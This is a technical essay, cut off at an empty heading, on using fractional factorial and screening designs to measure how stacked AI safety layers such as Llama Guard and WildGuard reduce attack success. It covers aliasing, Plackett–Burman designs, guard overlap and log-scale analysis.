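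For ten layers, a standard 64-run fraction provides enough equations for all the main effects and two-layer interactions, but it can't separate them all. Some of its 64 columns go to interactions among three or more layers, while some two-layer interactions have to share a column. *A Catalogue of Two-level and Three-level Fractional Factorial Designs with Small Runs* (Chen, Sun and Wu, 1993) lists a 64-run design in which 33 of the 45 two-layer interactions are **clear**, meaning that they are not aliased with any main effect or any other two-layer interaction. The other 12 are aliased in six pairs. Separating all 45 with a standard fraction takes 128 runs.

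Designs whose run counts aren't powers of two can come closer to the minimum number of runs. With eight layers, there are 37 unknowns to estimate. NIST mentions a 48-run design that can estimate all main effects and two-layer interactions, using 16 fewer runs than the standard fraction.

With five layers, there are 16 unknowns and 16 runs. This is the most efficient case in the table for estimating pairwise interactions, but it leaves no spare runs to check whether the three-layer interactions are negligible.

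### Minimum aberration

Two designs can have the same number of runs and the same resolution and still differ in how many interactions they alias. Chen and colleagues compare two resolution IV designs for seven factors in 32 runs. In letters, their defining relations are

I = DEFG = ABCDF = ABCEG

I = ABCF = ADEG = BCDEFG

Each four-letter word aliases three pairs of two-layer interactions. DEFG, for example, aliases DE with FG, DF with EG, and DG with EF. The better design has one four-letter word and so three aliased pairs, which leaves 15 of the 21 two-layer interactions clear. The worse design has two four-letter words and six aliased pairs, which leaves 9 clear.

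**Minimum aberration** is a criterion that Fries and Hunter proposed in 1980 for choosing between designs. The better design has fewer words of the shortest length. If the designs tie, the tester compares the number of words of the next length, and so on. NIST's catalogue lists minimum aberration designs, so a tester who takes a design from it doesn't need to count words.

The tester still has to decide which layer gets which letter. In the better seven-layer design, A, B and C don't appear in the four-letter word, so every two-layer interaction that involves one of them is clear. Those letters should go to the layers most likely to interact with others. In a stack that includes Llama Guard and WildGuard, labeling them A and B would let the tester estimate their overlap separately from every other two-layer interaction with no extra runs, while labeling them D and E would alias it with the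 interaction between F and G.

For eight layers in 32 runs, NIST gives a resolution IV design with three four-letter words and 13 clear interactions out of 28, all involving A or B. It compares this with another resolution IV design that has five four-letter words and only four clear interactions, the number in Chen and colleagues' catalogue. NIST lists five for the second design, but one of them, BG, is aliased with DF. A tester who made up generators and checked only the resolution could easily end up with the worse design.

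Minimum aberration treats all two-layer interactions as equally important, so a tester who cares about particular pairs can sometimes do better with another design. For nine layers in 32 runs, the minimum aberration design has 8 clear interactions, and the runner-up has 15. For ten layers, no 32-run design of resolution IV has a clear interaction, but the same catalogue includes a resolution III design with 14. In that design, three of the main effects are each aliased with an interaction. This might be acceptable if the tester can assign those three letters to layers that probably don't interact, such as an output guard and two controls that deal with something else.

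### A resolution IV experiment on a coding agent

The coding-agent experiment in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* has resolution IV. It measured how well the agent wrote input files for GEOS, a program that simulates underground physics. Although it was not a safety study and nobody attacked the agent, the components resemble safety layers because each is an add-on around a fixed model and can be on or off.

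R lets the agent search the simulator's documentation. S checks the files whenever the agent tries to finish and sends the agent back to work if they are invalid. X lets the agent run the same check while it is working. M adds a crib sheet to the agent's instructions. The score measures how closely the files match a reference version, from 0 to 1. Each configuration ran each of 17 tasks three times.

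| Components on | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.910 |
| R, M | 0.885 |
| S, M | 0.919 |
| R, S | 0.857 |
| X, M | 0.921 |
| R, X | 0.893 |
| S, X | 0.917 |
| R, S, X, M | 0.885 |

The main effects were −0.037 for R, +0.011 for X, +0.008 for M and −0.008 for S. Each has a standard error of about 0.009, estimated from the spread of the three repetitions. Only R's effect clearly differs from zero, and it is harmful.

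The researchers afterwards added the combination of S, X and M, which had the best forecast among those missing from the fraction. The best forecast overall was for X and M without S, which they had already run. The added combination's forecast from the main effects was 0.923, and it scored 0.911, about the same as the agent with no components. The gap between forecast and score is small enough to be noise. But the forecast relied on differences between S, X and M that were also no larger than noise, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

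The researchers had rejected one-at-a-time testing because it would miss a case where R and S help only in combination. They chose a resolution IV design to get most of the information from a full factorial with half the computation. But this design aliases the interaction between R and S with the one between X and M. The estimated sum of the two interactions is −0.010, and the scores can't be used to separate them. The design could have shown that some interaction was present, but not that it was between R and S.

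The same problem affects S and X, the two components that share a file checker. Their overlap should appear as an SX interaction, which is aliased with RM. The sum of the two interactions is +0.002. Perhaps the overlap hardly matters for these tasks, or perhaps RM cancels it out. Running the other eight combinations would be one way to find out.

The ranking also changed with the task. The researchers adapted the components to OpenFOAM, a simulator of fluid flow, and ran the same eight combinations once each on 30 tasks. S, which had seemed slightly harmful, now had an effect of +0.168, and the other three components had effects within 0.007 of zero. A ranking of safety layers could change just as much with a different set of attacks, and higher resolution would not prevent that.

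### Is resolution IV enough?

Resolution IV is a popular compromise because it separates main effects from two-layer interactions with only twice the runs of resolution III, or sometimes with no extra runs. It mostly works well for ranking layers by their average effect. In the four-layer example, it ranked all four correctly despite an overlap of almost 25 points between two of the guards. The ranking is less reliable among weak layers, where a three-layer interaction can be larger than the effects being compared.

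The advice fails for statements about pairs of layers. "Llama Guard and WildGuard catch the same attacks, so we can drop one" is a statement about the AB interaction, and a resolution IV design may estimate AB only in a sum with other interactions. For eight layers in 16 runs, Box and Hunter's alias table groups the 28 two-layer interactions into seven sets of four, so a large estimate could come from any of the four interactions in its set. With ten layers in 32 runs, there are at most 21 estimates for 45 interactions.

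Testers can try to guess which pair is responsible. In the filtration experiment, the 16.2 minutes was the sum of three interactions: water supply with caustic soda, raw material with filter cloth, and holding time with recycling. Box and Hunter thought the first was by far the most likely, since water and caustic soda were also the factors with the largest main effects. Further runs with well water, slow addition of caustic soda and everything else as usual did bring filtration down to around 40 minutes.

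That guess was fairly safe because most of the seven factors seemed to do nothing on their own. In a safety stack, most layers presumably do something, since people chose to install them. In the four-layer example, AC + BD came to +12.9. Most of that is BD, which is large only because B and D are both effective, so each has fewer attacks left to stop when the other is on. A tester might well attribute it to AC instead, because A and C are both guards that read finished answers and D is a different kind of layer. Going by the size of the main effects would have given the right answer here, but the tester couldn't confirm it from the eight runs.

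A correct ranking of layers by main effect may not be enough for an operator to decide which layer to drop. In the example, that ranking is B, A, D, C. Removing one layer at a time from the full stack raises the residual by 7.7 points for D, 7.1 for B, 5.0 for A and 0.5 for C. The invented layer D has only the third-largest main effect, but removing it raises the residual most because no other layer duplicates its work. The operator needs these four increases, which depend on the four configurations with exactly three layers on, and none of those configurations is in the fraction.

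## Plackett–Burman and other screening designs

The smallest resolution III fraction for eleven layers takes 16 runs. In 1946 Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs whose run counts only need to be multiples of four, including one that tests eleven factors in 12 runs. At Luo and Han's rate, those 12 runs would take about 362,000 queries, compared with 62 million for all 2,048 configurations.

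### Eleven layers in twelve runs

Plackett and Burman created their designs during wartime, when they needed to study many variables at once to develop a proximity fuse for anti-aircraft fire (Box and Bisgaard, 1992, *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?*). They assumed that interactions between factors were negligible. Torbeck (2012), in *Placket–Burman Designs*, finds this reasonable for the original use, setting tolerances for parts in a simple mechanical assembly, because those parts did not interact. The assumption is less likely to hold for two guards that read the same answer.

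To build the 12-run table, start with the row + + − + + + − − − + −. Move every sign one place to the right, and put the sign that falls off the end at the front. Doing this ten times gives eleven rows, and a row of minus signs completes the table. (The letters skip I, which already stands for the column of plus signs.)

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
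| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + |
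| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |

Each layer is on in six runs and off in the other six. Within each group, every other layer is on three times and off three times, so the main effects of the other ten layers cancel out when a tester compares the two groups. The design is **saturated**, meaning that estimating the mean and eleven main effects uses all the information in the 12 runs. NIST also gives tables with 20 and 24 runs, for up to 19 and 23 factors.

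NIST prints the 12-run table with a row of plus signs instead of the row of minus signs, which amounts to swapping on and off. For a safety stack, this means testing the full stack and eleven configurations with five layers on, whereas the table above tests the undefended system and eleven configurations with six layers on.

### A third of every interaction

In a standard fraction, an interaction's column either matches a main effect's column exactly (perhaps with the signs reversed) or is balanced against it. In the 12-run design, the columns can also match in part, which is called **partial aliasing**. For example, the AB column, which is the product of columns A and B, has the same sign as column C in four runs and the opposite sign in eight. Since (4 − 8) ÷ 12 = −1/3, the estimate for C includes minus a third of the AB interaction.

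The same happens for every pair. An interaction leaks into the main effects of all nine layers outside the pair, with a weight of +1/3 or −1/3, and not into those of the two layers in it. Seen from the other side, as Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, point out, each main effect is partially aliased with all 45 interactions among the other ten factors:

estimate for C = C + ⅓ × (45 interactions, some added and some subtracted)

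Suppose a stack has eleven layers, A and B overlap by 24.7 points, as Llama Guard and WildGuard do, and no other layers interact. The estimated effect of each of the other nine layers is then off by 24.7 ÷ 3, or about 8.2 points, which is more than guard C's whole effect of −6.0 in the three-guard data. A layer that does nothing can look more useful than guard C really is, and a layer as effective as guard C is estimated at either −14.2 or +2.2.

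In the table above, six layers (C, D, E, G, H and L) look 8.2 points more protective than they are, and three (F, J and K) look 8.2 points less protective. Any pair of overlapping layers produces the same six-to-three split, but NIST's version of the design reverses it. As with the half fractions, including the undefended run tends to make the layers look more protective than they are.

Woods and Lewis note that in the 16-run standard fraction, each interaction instead biases at most one main effect, but by the interaction's full size. One layer's estimated effect would be wrong by 24.7 points and the other ten would be unaffected. The squared errors add up to the same total in both designs. I expect nine errors of 8 points to do less harm than one of 25 when picking out two or three strong layers. They are worse for ranking weak layers against each other, because they affect almost every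 comparison.

A stack with fewer than eleven layers leaves some columns empty, and the tester can use these to check for error or interactions. Box and Bisgaard reanalyzed a ten-factor experiment on surface defects in car instrument panels and used the eleventh column to estimate error. In red-teaming, if each residual were based on about a thousand outcomes, the random error in an effect would be under one percentage point. An apparent effect of 8 points in an empty column would therefore have to come from interactions, although the column would not show which ones.

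### Finding the interaction by regression

Unlike in a half fraction, the columns for C and AB differ in the 12-run design, so both effects can go into the same regression. Hamada and Wu (1992), in *Analysis of designed experiments with complex aliasing*, used this to turn what statisticians had regarded as the designs' main liability into an advantage. Xu, Phoa and Wong (2008), in *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs*, set out the procedure:

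1. Fit the main effects, along with any interactions that are not aliased with them, and keep the significant ones.
2. Add the two-factor interactions that involve at least one of the effects kept so far. Select among all of these by adding one term at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most.
3. Put all the main effects back in as candidates beside the terms selected in step 2, and select again in the same way.

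The analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

This can be tried on the three guards by assigning them to columns A, B and C and adding eight invented layers that do nothing. Each run's result is the published residual for whichever guards are on.

| Layer | True main effect | Estimate from main effects alone | Estimate with AB also in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Llama Guard 3) | −36.2 | −37.4 | −37.4 |
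| B (WildGuard) | −40.1 | −41.4 | −41.4 |
| C (YuFeng-XGuard-Reason) | −6.0 | −14.2 | −6.0 |
| The eight idle layers | 0 | −11.5 to +7.5 | −2.9 to +2.7 |

In step 1, A and B stand out clearly, but C does not, because two of the idle layers have estimates of −11.5, nearly as large as C's. In step 2, adding AB raises the share of the variation explained from 80 to 98 percent. In step 3, C is the strongest remaining candidate, and its estimate is now correct. With C in the model, the estimate for AB is also correct, at +24.7. Twelve of the 2,048 possible configurations were enough to find the three working layers and the one large overlap.

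This works because the 12 runs contain all eight combinations of A, B and C, four of them twice. Box and Bisgaard report that the same is true of all 165 possible choices of three factors from the eleven, so the tester doesn't need to know in advance which three layers matter. With four active factors, the runs no longer contain every combination, but Xu and colleagues note that the four main effects and all six two-factor interactions can still be estimated if higher-order interactions are negligible.

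In one example, Hamada and Wu reanalyzed a 12-run experiment on how seven factors affect the fatigue life of weld-repaired castings. The original analysis found a large effect for factor F and a smaller, doubtful one for D, and its model explained 59 percent of the variation. The sign of D's effect contradicted earlier work. When Hamada and Wu replaced D with the interaction between F and another factor, G, the model explained 89 percent. The original estimate for D had included a third of the FG interaction, which accounts for more than half of D's apparent effect. The original analysis had not detected an effect of G.

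The procedure assumes that only a few effects are active and that two factors interact only if at least one of them has its own effect. It can fail badly when most layers work. Suppose eleven layers each independently stop 20 percent of the attacks that reach them. All eleven configurations with six layers on then have the same residual, 26.2, and only the undefended run differs. Every layer gets an estimated effect of −12.3, when the true main effect is −7.0. Adding up the estimated main effects gives a forecast of −35 for the full stack, whose true residual is 8.6. Regression can't fix this, because the 12 results contain only two different numbers, and there are 67 unknowns even without the three-layer interactions.

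Less extreme stacks may be more misleading, because their results would vary enough for the regression to select an interaction. In the guard example, step 2 had 19 candidate interactions and only 12 results to fit. Some of those candidates will match the results fairly well by chance, and when the data contain several real interactions, the first one selected may not be one of them.

### Other designs and what they assume

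The table compares the main options for eleven layers.

| Design | Runs | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Supersaturated | 11 or fewer | No interactions, and few layers with any effect |
| Fixed number of layers on | 11 or more | No interactions |
| Plackett–Burman | 12 | No interactions, or few enough to find by regression |
| Standard fraction, resolution III | 16 | No two-layer interactions |
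| Definitive screening | About 23 | No three-layer interactions, and a middle setting for each layer |
| Each layer alone and each layer missing | 24 | No three-layer interactions |
| Standard fraction, resolution IV | 32 | No three-layer interactions |

The assumptions are those needed to estimate main effects. None of these designs can separate all 55 two-layer interactions.

**Supersaturated designs** have too few runs to estimate even the mean and all the main effects. Woods and Lewis give an example with ten factors in six runs, made by taking half of the 12-run Plackett–Burman table. Any two of its columns have a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3, so each main effect biases the simple estimates of the others. A layer as strong as WildGuard, with an effect of −40, would shift the estimates of all nine other layers by 13 points, even with no interactions. Woods and Lewis say the designs have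 been controversial, but cite evidence that they work when only a few factors are active and their effects are large.

*The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) compared several supersaturated designs in simulations, and the analysis methods found the fewest active factors in the most extreme design, which had 26 factors in 12 runs. In *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026) simulated 80 candidate factors, five of them active. They compared a single batch of runs, analyzed with the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero), with a sequential procedure that adds runs in rounds and drops weak candidates. With strong effects, the single batch wrongly selected 20 percent of the inactive factors and missed 3 percent of the active ones, while the sequential procedure wrongly selected 2 percent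 and missed 14 percent. With weaker effects, the sequential procedure missed 43 percent of the active factors and the single batch missed 25 percent.

Han and colleagues wanted a short list of factors to study further, so they could tolerate missing some. A tester who removes every layer not on the list would remove working protections that the screen missed. Han and colleagues' default method also fails when interactions dominate the results, unless the analyst replaces the linear model used to score the factors.

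**Definitive screening designs**, which Bradley Jones and Christopher Nachtsheim introduced in 2011, test every factor at three settings (low, middle and high). A design for k factors generally needs 2k + 1 runs. All but one of the runs come in pairs. The second run in each pair swaps the high and low settings of the first, and one factor stays at its middle setting in both. Because of this pairing, two-factor interactions don't bias the estimates of main effects. The middle settings make it possible to detect whether a factor's effect is curved. Two-factor interactions remain partially aliased with each other.

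A filter with an adjustable threshold has a natural middle setting, but a safety prompt or a login requirement doesn't. In 2013 Jones and Nachtsheim published two ways of adding any number of two-level factors to a definitive screening design. The two methods have different strengths, and *Two-level augmented definitive screening designs* (Nachtsheim, Shen and Lin, 2017) constructs compromises between them. *Screening designs for continuous and categorical factors* (Jones, Lekivetz and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer class that combines m three-level factors with m − 1 two-level factors in 2m runs. Six adjustable filters and five on/off layers would fit into 12 runs, although such a design is also saturated. If every layer is simply on or off, there is no curvature to detect and little reason to choose a definitive design over a resolution IV fraction.

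### Fixing how many components are on

Sometimes a tester has to limit how many components are on at once. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) studies designs in which every run has the same number of components on, and tries them on prompts for a language model. The components were 15 candidate instructions, such as thinking step by step, setting up equations or checking the answer. Each prompt contained exactly three, because models follow instructions less reliably when there are many of them. Each design tested 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 grade-school math problems with every prompt.

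A good design of this kind uses each component about equally often, and each pair of components about equally often. With 21 prompts of three components, each of the 15 components appears in four or five prompts. The prompts can cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs never appear together. Xie and colleagues fitted only main effects, and the design would not have supported estimating much else.

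The researchers built nine designs by different methods, including three tuned with a small pilot experiment and one drawn at random. All three tuned designs identified the same two instructions as harmful: defining variables and setting up equations, and organizing the information in a table. Two of the three also identified solving each part separately and thinking step by step as helpful.

For each design, Xie and colleagues then built one prompt from the three components that ranked best and another from the three that ranked worst, and tested both on new problems. With no added instructions, the model got about 83 percent right. For eight of the nine designs, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points, so the harmful components were real and easy to find. Only three of the "best" prompts raised accuracy noticeably, by 1.8, 1.1 and 1.1 points, with standard errors of 1.3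 to 1.6. One of the three came from the random design.

The tuned designs' gains here are so close to their standard errors that they could easily be chance, though Xie and colleagues see a narrow advantage. The tuned design that best fit its own 21 runs explained 95 percent of the variation, yet it was the one whose "worst" prompt failed the test, and its "best" prompt didn't help either. With 15 coefficients and only 21 results, a close fit is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

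### When everything is on

A design that turns on only a fixed number of safety layers in each run leaves out the full stack, which is usually the configuration that the operator deploys. This was not a problem for the math prompt, which was never meant to use all 15 instructions.

The missing configuration can't be recovered by adding up effects. When every run has the same number of layers on, switching one on always means switching another off. The runs show whether one layer is better than another, but not what an additional layer contributes. Take the three runs with exactly two guards on, with residuals of 16.3, 29.5 and 25.4. Suppose that the guards' effects simply add up, starting from an undefended residual of μ. For any value of μ, some set of effects fits the three runs perfectly, and the forecast for all three guards together is

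35.6 − μ ÷ 2

The three runs alone are therefore compatible with any forecast. Setting μ to 100 gives the same impossible value, −14.4, as the half fraction made up of these three runs and the undefended run.

A tester could instead fix the number of layers that are off. With eleven layers and two off in each run, there are 55 possible configurations, all close to the deployed system. The estimated effects would describe how the layers perform in a nearly complete stack. Adding a run with the full stack would provide a baseline for comparison. The tester would learn little about how each layer performs alone, but an operator deciding which layers to remove may not need to know that.

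Woods and Lewis describe an older design that has one run with every factor off, one run for each factor alone, one run for each factor missing from the full set, and one run with every factor on. For eleven layers, this takes 24 runs. The design gives two simple effects for each layer, one when it is the only layer and one when it completes the stack, and neither depends on assumptions about interactions. For Llama Guard, these effects are −67.0 and −10.0. Their average, −38.5, differs from its main effect of −36.2 by the three-layer interaction. Half the difference between them, 28.5, is the sum of Llama Guard's interactions with the other two guards.

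With eleven layers, that sum would cover ten interactions, and the tester could not tell which one was responsible. Separating them takes another 45 runs, each with only two layers on. Each main effect estimate also uses only four runs, compared with all 12 in the Plackett–Burman design, so it has more random error. But developers commonly test layers alone, remove them one at a time and attack the complete system. A developer who does all three for every layer, with the same attacks and goals, has already run this design.

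## When small designs are justified: sparsity, hierarchy, heredity and independent layers

A tester who uses a 12-run Plackett–Burman design to estimate the main effects of eleven layers must assume that the 2,036 interactions among them are small or rare enough to handle. Statisticians defend such assumptions with three rules of thumb about which effects are usually large. These rules come from experience with factories and machines, so a tester of safety layers needs another reason to rely on them. If the layers fail independently, we can work out exactly when the rules hold, which depends on how strong the layers are and on whether the tester analyzes percentages or their logarithms.

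### Three rules of thumb

**Effect sparsity** means that a few effects account for most of the variation in the results. **Effect hierarchy** means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions. **Effect heredity** means that interactions occur among factors that also have main effects. Under strong heredity, an AB interaction requires main effects of both A and B, while under weak heredity one of them is enough. The documentation for the statistics program JMP applies both forms to interactions of more than two factors. For example, an ABC interaction requires A, B, C, AB, AC and BC under strong heredity, but under weak heredity a chain such as B and BC is enough.

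Hierarchy lets a tester read the sum A + BCD as an estimate of A. Sparsity makes it reasonable to look for a few large effects in very few runs. Heredity shortens the list of interactions to search, which is how Hamada and Wu's regression procedure finds interactions in a 12-run design.

JMP's guideline for sparsity is that a screening design should have at least twice as many runs as there are effects likely to be significant. By that standard, 12 runs are enough for six effects. A stack of eleven layers that all work would need 22 runs for the main effects alone.

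In *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, a 2006 doctoral thesis at MIT, Li analyzed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments to measure how far sparsity, hierarchy and heredity hold. Li also found a fourth regularity, that most active two-factor interactions were "synergistic". In this sense of the word, the interactions usually raise a result further when engineers use the main effects to raise it, but usually counteract the main effects when engineers use them to lower it.

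The SKF bearings fit the first half of this pattern. Safety layers fit the second, because the goal is to reduce attack success. In Luo and Han's complete sets of three output guards and three input guards, all six two-guard interactions are positive, so each counteracts the main effects.

I am cautious about carrying the sparsity assumption over from engineering. Engineers often test factors because they don't know which ones matter, and many turn out to do nothing. Safety layers are less likely to do nothing, because people chose to install them.

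### Heredity for layers that only block

For layers that can only block, heredity follows from arithmetic. Adding such a layer never lets through an attack that the others would have stopped, so its simple effects are all zero or negative, apart from chance. Its main effect is the average of those simple effects. Any interaction involving the layer is an average of the same simple effects with half the signs reversed, so it can't be larger in size than the main effect.

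A blocking layer with no main effect therefore has no interactions either, which is strong heredity. For the same reason, no interaction can exceed the smallest main effect among its layers. For the output guards, AB is 24.7 points against main effects of 36.2 and 40.1, and AC is 3.8 points against C's 6.0. This limit doesn't justify the half fractions, because they add AB to the estimate for C, which is outside that interaction and can be much weaker than A or B.

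Layers that rewrite the prompt have no such guarantee. Suppose a safety prompt lowers the residual by 10 points when an input filter is off and raises it by 10 points when the filter is on. Its main effect is zero and its interaction with the filter is +10 points. A tester relying on strong heredity would discard the prompt as inactive and never look for the interaction.

### Independent layers on the percentage scale

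Hierarchy is harder to justify, even for layers that have nothing to do with each other. People who recommend stacking usually have a multiplication in mind. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, if the layers fail independently, an attack succeeds with a probability equal to the product of their miss rates. Write q for the fraction of attacks that a layer lets through. Then

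residual = 100 × (product of q over the active layers)

To find the main effects and interactions hidden in this product, we need to write it in the −1/+1 code. A layer contributes a factor of q when it is on and 1 when it is off, and a single expression covers both cases:

½ × (1 + q) − ½ × (1 − q)·x

Taking ½ × (1 + q) outside leaves 1 − r·x, where r = (1 − q) ÷ (1 + q). For three layers, the residual is therefore

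y = m × (1 − r_A·x_A) × (1 − r_B·x_B) × (1 − r_C·x_C)

where m, the mean over all eight configurations, is 100 times the three factors of ½ × (1 + q). Multiplying out the brackets and comparing the terms with the usual formula for y gives

A = −2m × r_A

AB = +2m × r_A × r_B

ABC = −2m × r_A × r_B × r_C

Adding a layer to an effect multiplies the effect's size by that layer's r and reverses its sign. AB is positive, which matches the pattern Li found in engineering, even though the layers here are independent.

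| Share of attacks let through (q) | Share stopped | Size of AB relative to A, if this is layer B (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

Hierarchy holds very well for weak layers, but both hierarchy and sparsity fail for strong ones. Three independent layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks have main effects of −27 percentage points, two-layer interactions of +22 and a three-layer interaction of −18. If all three were perfect, attacks would succeed only in the undefended run, and all seven effects would be 25 points in size. Improving the layers therefore makes the stack less suitable for a small design if the analysis uses percentages.

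The same formulas show how much of the interaction between the output guards comes from multiplication alone. The middle column of the next table uses only the three residuals measured with one guard on.

| Effect | If the guards failed independently | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| A (Llama Guard 3) | −39.9 | −36.2 |
| B (WildGuard) | −43.4 | −40.1 |
| C (YuFeng-XGuard-Reason) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| AB | +21.8 | +24.7 |
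| AC | +3.4 | +3.8 |
| BC | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| ABC | −1.9 | −2.4 |

If the two guards were independent, the AB interaction would still be 21.8 points, almost nine-tenths of the measured one. Two independent guards that each stop about two-thirds of attacks will overlap on about four-ninths of them. A large positive interaction on the percentage scale is therefore weak evidence that two guards share blind spots.

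Weak layers can also distort the estimates if there are enough of them. Suppose eleven independent layers each stop 10 percent of attacks. A two-layer interaction is only a nineteenth of the size of a main effect, so hierarchy holds for every pair. But each estimate in the 12-run design contains a third of each of 45 such interactions, all with the same sign. With the table that includes the undefended run, every layer's estimate is −7.8 points, whereas the true main effect is −6.0. This 30 percent error is tolerable for many purposes, but it is much larger than the size of any single interaction would suggest.

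### Taking logarithms

A logarithm turns a product into a sum:

log residual = log 100 + (sum of log q over the active layers)

On this scale, switching on an independent layer always adds the same amount, log q, so there are no interactions. The tester analyzes the logarithms as before, then converts each effect back into a multiplying factor. A factor of 0.5 means the layer halves the attack success rate, whether from 80 percent to 40 or from 2 percent to 1.

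The table shows the factor by which each output guard multiplies the residual, depending on which other guards are on. The last column is the log-scale main effect converted back to a factor, so it is the geometric mean of the factor over all four settings.

| Guard | Alone | Beside A | Beside B | Beside C | Beside both others | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
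| B | 0.29 | 0.49 | | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 | | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Guard C's effect looks much more consistent as a factor than in percentage points. In percentage points, it shrank from 15.8 when C was used alone to 0.9 when both other guards were on. As a factor, it ranges only from 0.84 to 0.94, so C stops 6 to 16 percent of whatever reaches it. The effect of A still depends a lot on whether B is on, and vice versa, but both effects barely depend on C.

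Taking logarithms of the results can make a small design's forecast accurate. When eleven layers each stopped 20 percent of attacks, the 12-run design analyzed in percentages forecast a residual of −35 percent for the full stack. Using logarithms of the same 12 results gives every layer a factor of exactly 0.8 and a forecast of 8.6 percent, which is correct. This forecast assumes that the layers act independently, and the tester can't check that assumption because the 12 results take only two different values.

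They also help at resolution IV. In the four-layer example, the three-layer interaction ABD distorted the estimate for C. The invented layer D halves attack success whichever guards are on, so ABD is zero on the log scale. The same eight runs then give the correct factor of 0.89 for C, and 0.503 for D, whose true value is 0.5. The overlap between A and B remains, but at resolution IV it doesn't bias the main effects.

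Taking logarithms requires no extra queries, and I think it is a better default than percentages for layers that block. An operator will still want the attack success rate of the final stack, so after fitting the model in logarithms, the tester should convert the forecasts for whole configurations back to percentages.

### What logarithms cannot fix

Llama Guard and WildGuard together leave 16.3, although independence predicts 9.6. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express such a gap with an exact identity for two layers that judge the same inputs:

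joint success = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which attacks get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. Multiplying p₁ by p₂ gives the rate at which attacks get past both layers only when ρ is zero. If we treat the residuals as these rates, ρ is about 0.31 for the two guards.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of gates that approve or block the actions of AI agents, uses logarithms to express overlap as a number of layers:

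equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) ÷ log(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

On a measure that counts two independent layers as two, Llama Guard and WildGuard together count as 1.55 layers. Yang's own results show that the count depends on the kinds of layer. A rule-based gate and an AI judge together count as close to two, while pairs of AI judges count as 1.2 to 1.6.

This remaining overlap is enough to make a half fraction misleading. In the half with I = +ABC, guard C's estimated factor is 1.16, which would mean that it raises attack success by 16 percent, but its true average factor is 0.89. The other half gives 0.68, so C appears to stop about a third of attacks instead of a ninth. As on the percentage scale, C's estimate includes the AB interaction, which is smaller on the log scale but still more than twice the size of C's own effect.

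Using logarithms also removes a useful warning, because a model fitted to logarithms can never forecast a negative residual, however badly its assumptions fail. On the percentage scale, the half with the undefended run forecast an impossible negative residual for all three guards. In logarithms, the same four runs forecast 11.1, which is closer to the measured 15.4 but still too low, and nothing about that figure would alert the tester.

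Changing the scale barely reduces some interactions. For the SKF bearings, multiplying the separate improvements predicts a relative life of 27 with both changes, but the measured value was 106. No change of scale that keeps the results in the same order can remove an interaction in which one layer reverses the effect of another, such as when a safety prompt helps without a filter but harms with it.

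#### Configurations with no successful attacks

Zero has no logarithm, which matters for good stacks because the best configurations are the most likely to have no successful attacks. Maiorano's fully defended server, for example, had no findings.

The quickest remedy is to add a small constant, often 0.5, to every count, but the result can depend heavily on the constant. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, adding 0.5 gives a residual of about 0.05 percent, and adding 1 gives about 0.1 percent. Their natural logarithms differ by 0.69, which shifts the estimated effects in an eight-run experiment by 0.17, more than the whole effect of guard C (0.12). A tester who uses a constant should repeat the analysis with another to see whether the ranking changes.

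A second option is to report an upper limit on the success rate. If none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 attempts, the limit is about 3 percent. Yang takes this approach when a stack has no joint misses, and gives only a lower bound on the number of equivalent layers.

A third option is to fit a regression to the individual attempts, each recorded as a success or a failure, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed use a logistic model, which works with the logarithm of the odds of success. This is nearly the same as the logarithm of the success rate when the rate is low, but very different when it is high. Suppose the undefended success rate is 95 percent and two independent layers each halve it. The first layer lowers the log odds by 3.0 and the second by only 1.1, so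 an interaction appears on the logistic scale even though the layers are independent. Luo and Han's undefended success rates were between 91 and 100 percent, where this problem occurs. A regression for the logarithm of the probability itself avoids it, although such models can be harder to fit.

If every configuration with both A and B on has zero successes, the data only set a limit on how badly the two overlap, and no remedy can turn that limit into an estimate. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly defended model as their main target because a layer's failures can be correlated with another's only if it sometimes fails.

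Low residuals are noisy on the log scale even when they are not zero. With 1,000 independent attempts, the natural log of the success rate has a standard error of 0.22 for a configuration with 20 successes and 0.014 for one with 842. If all runs are weighted equally, an estimated effect depends heavily on the least precise ones. Weighting the runs by precision, or fitting the regression to individual attempts, reduces this problem.

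### Guards that overlap and guards that complement each other

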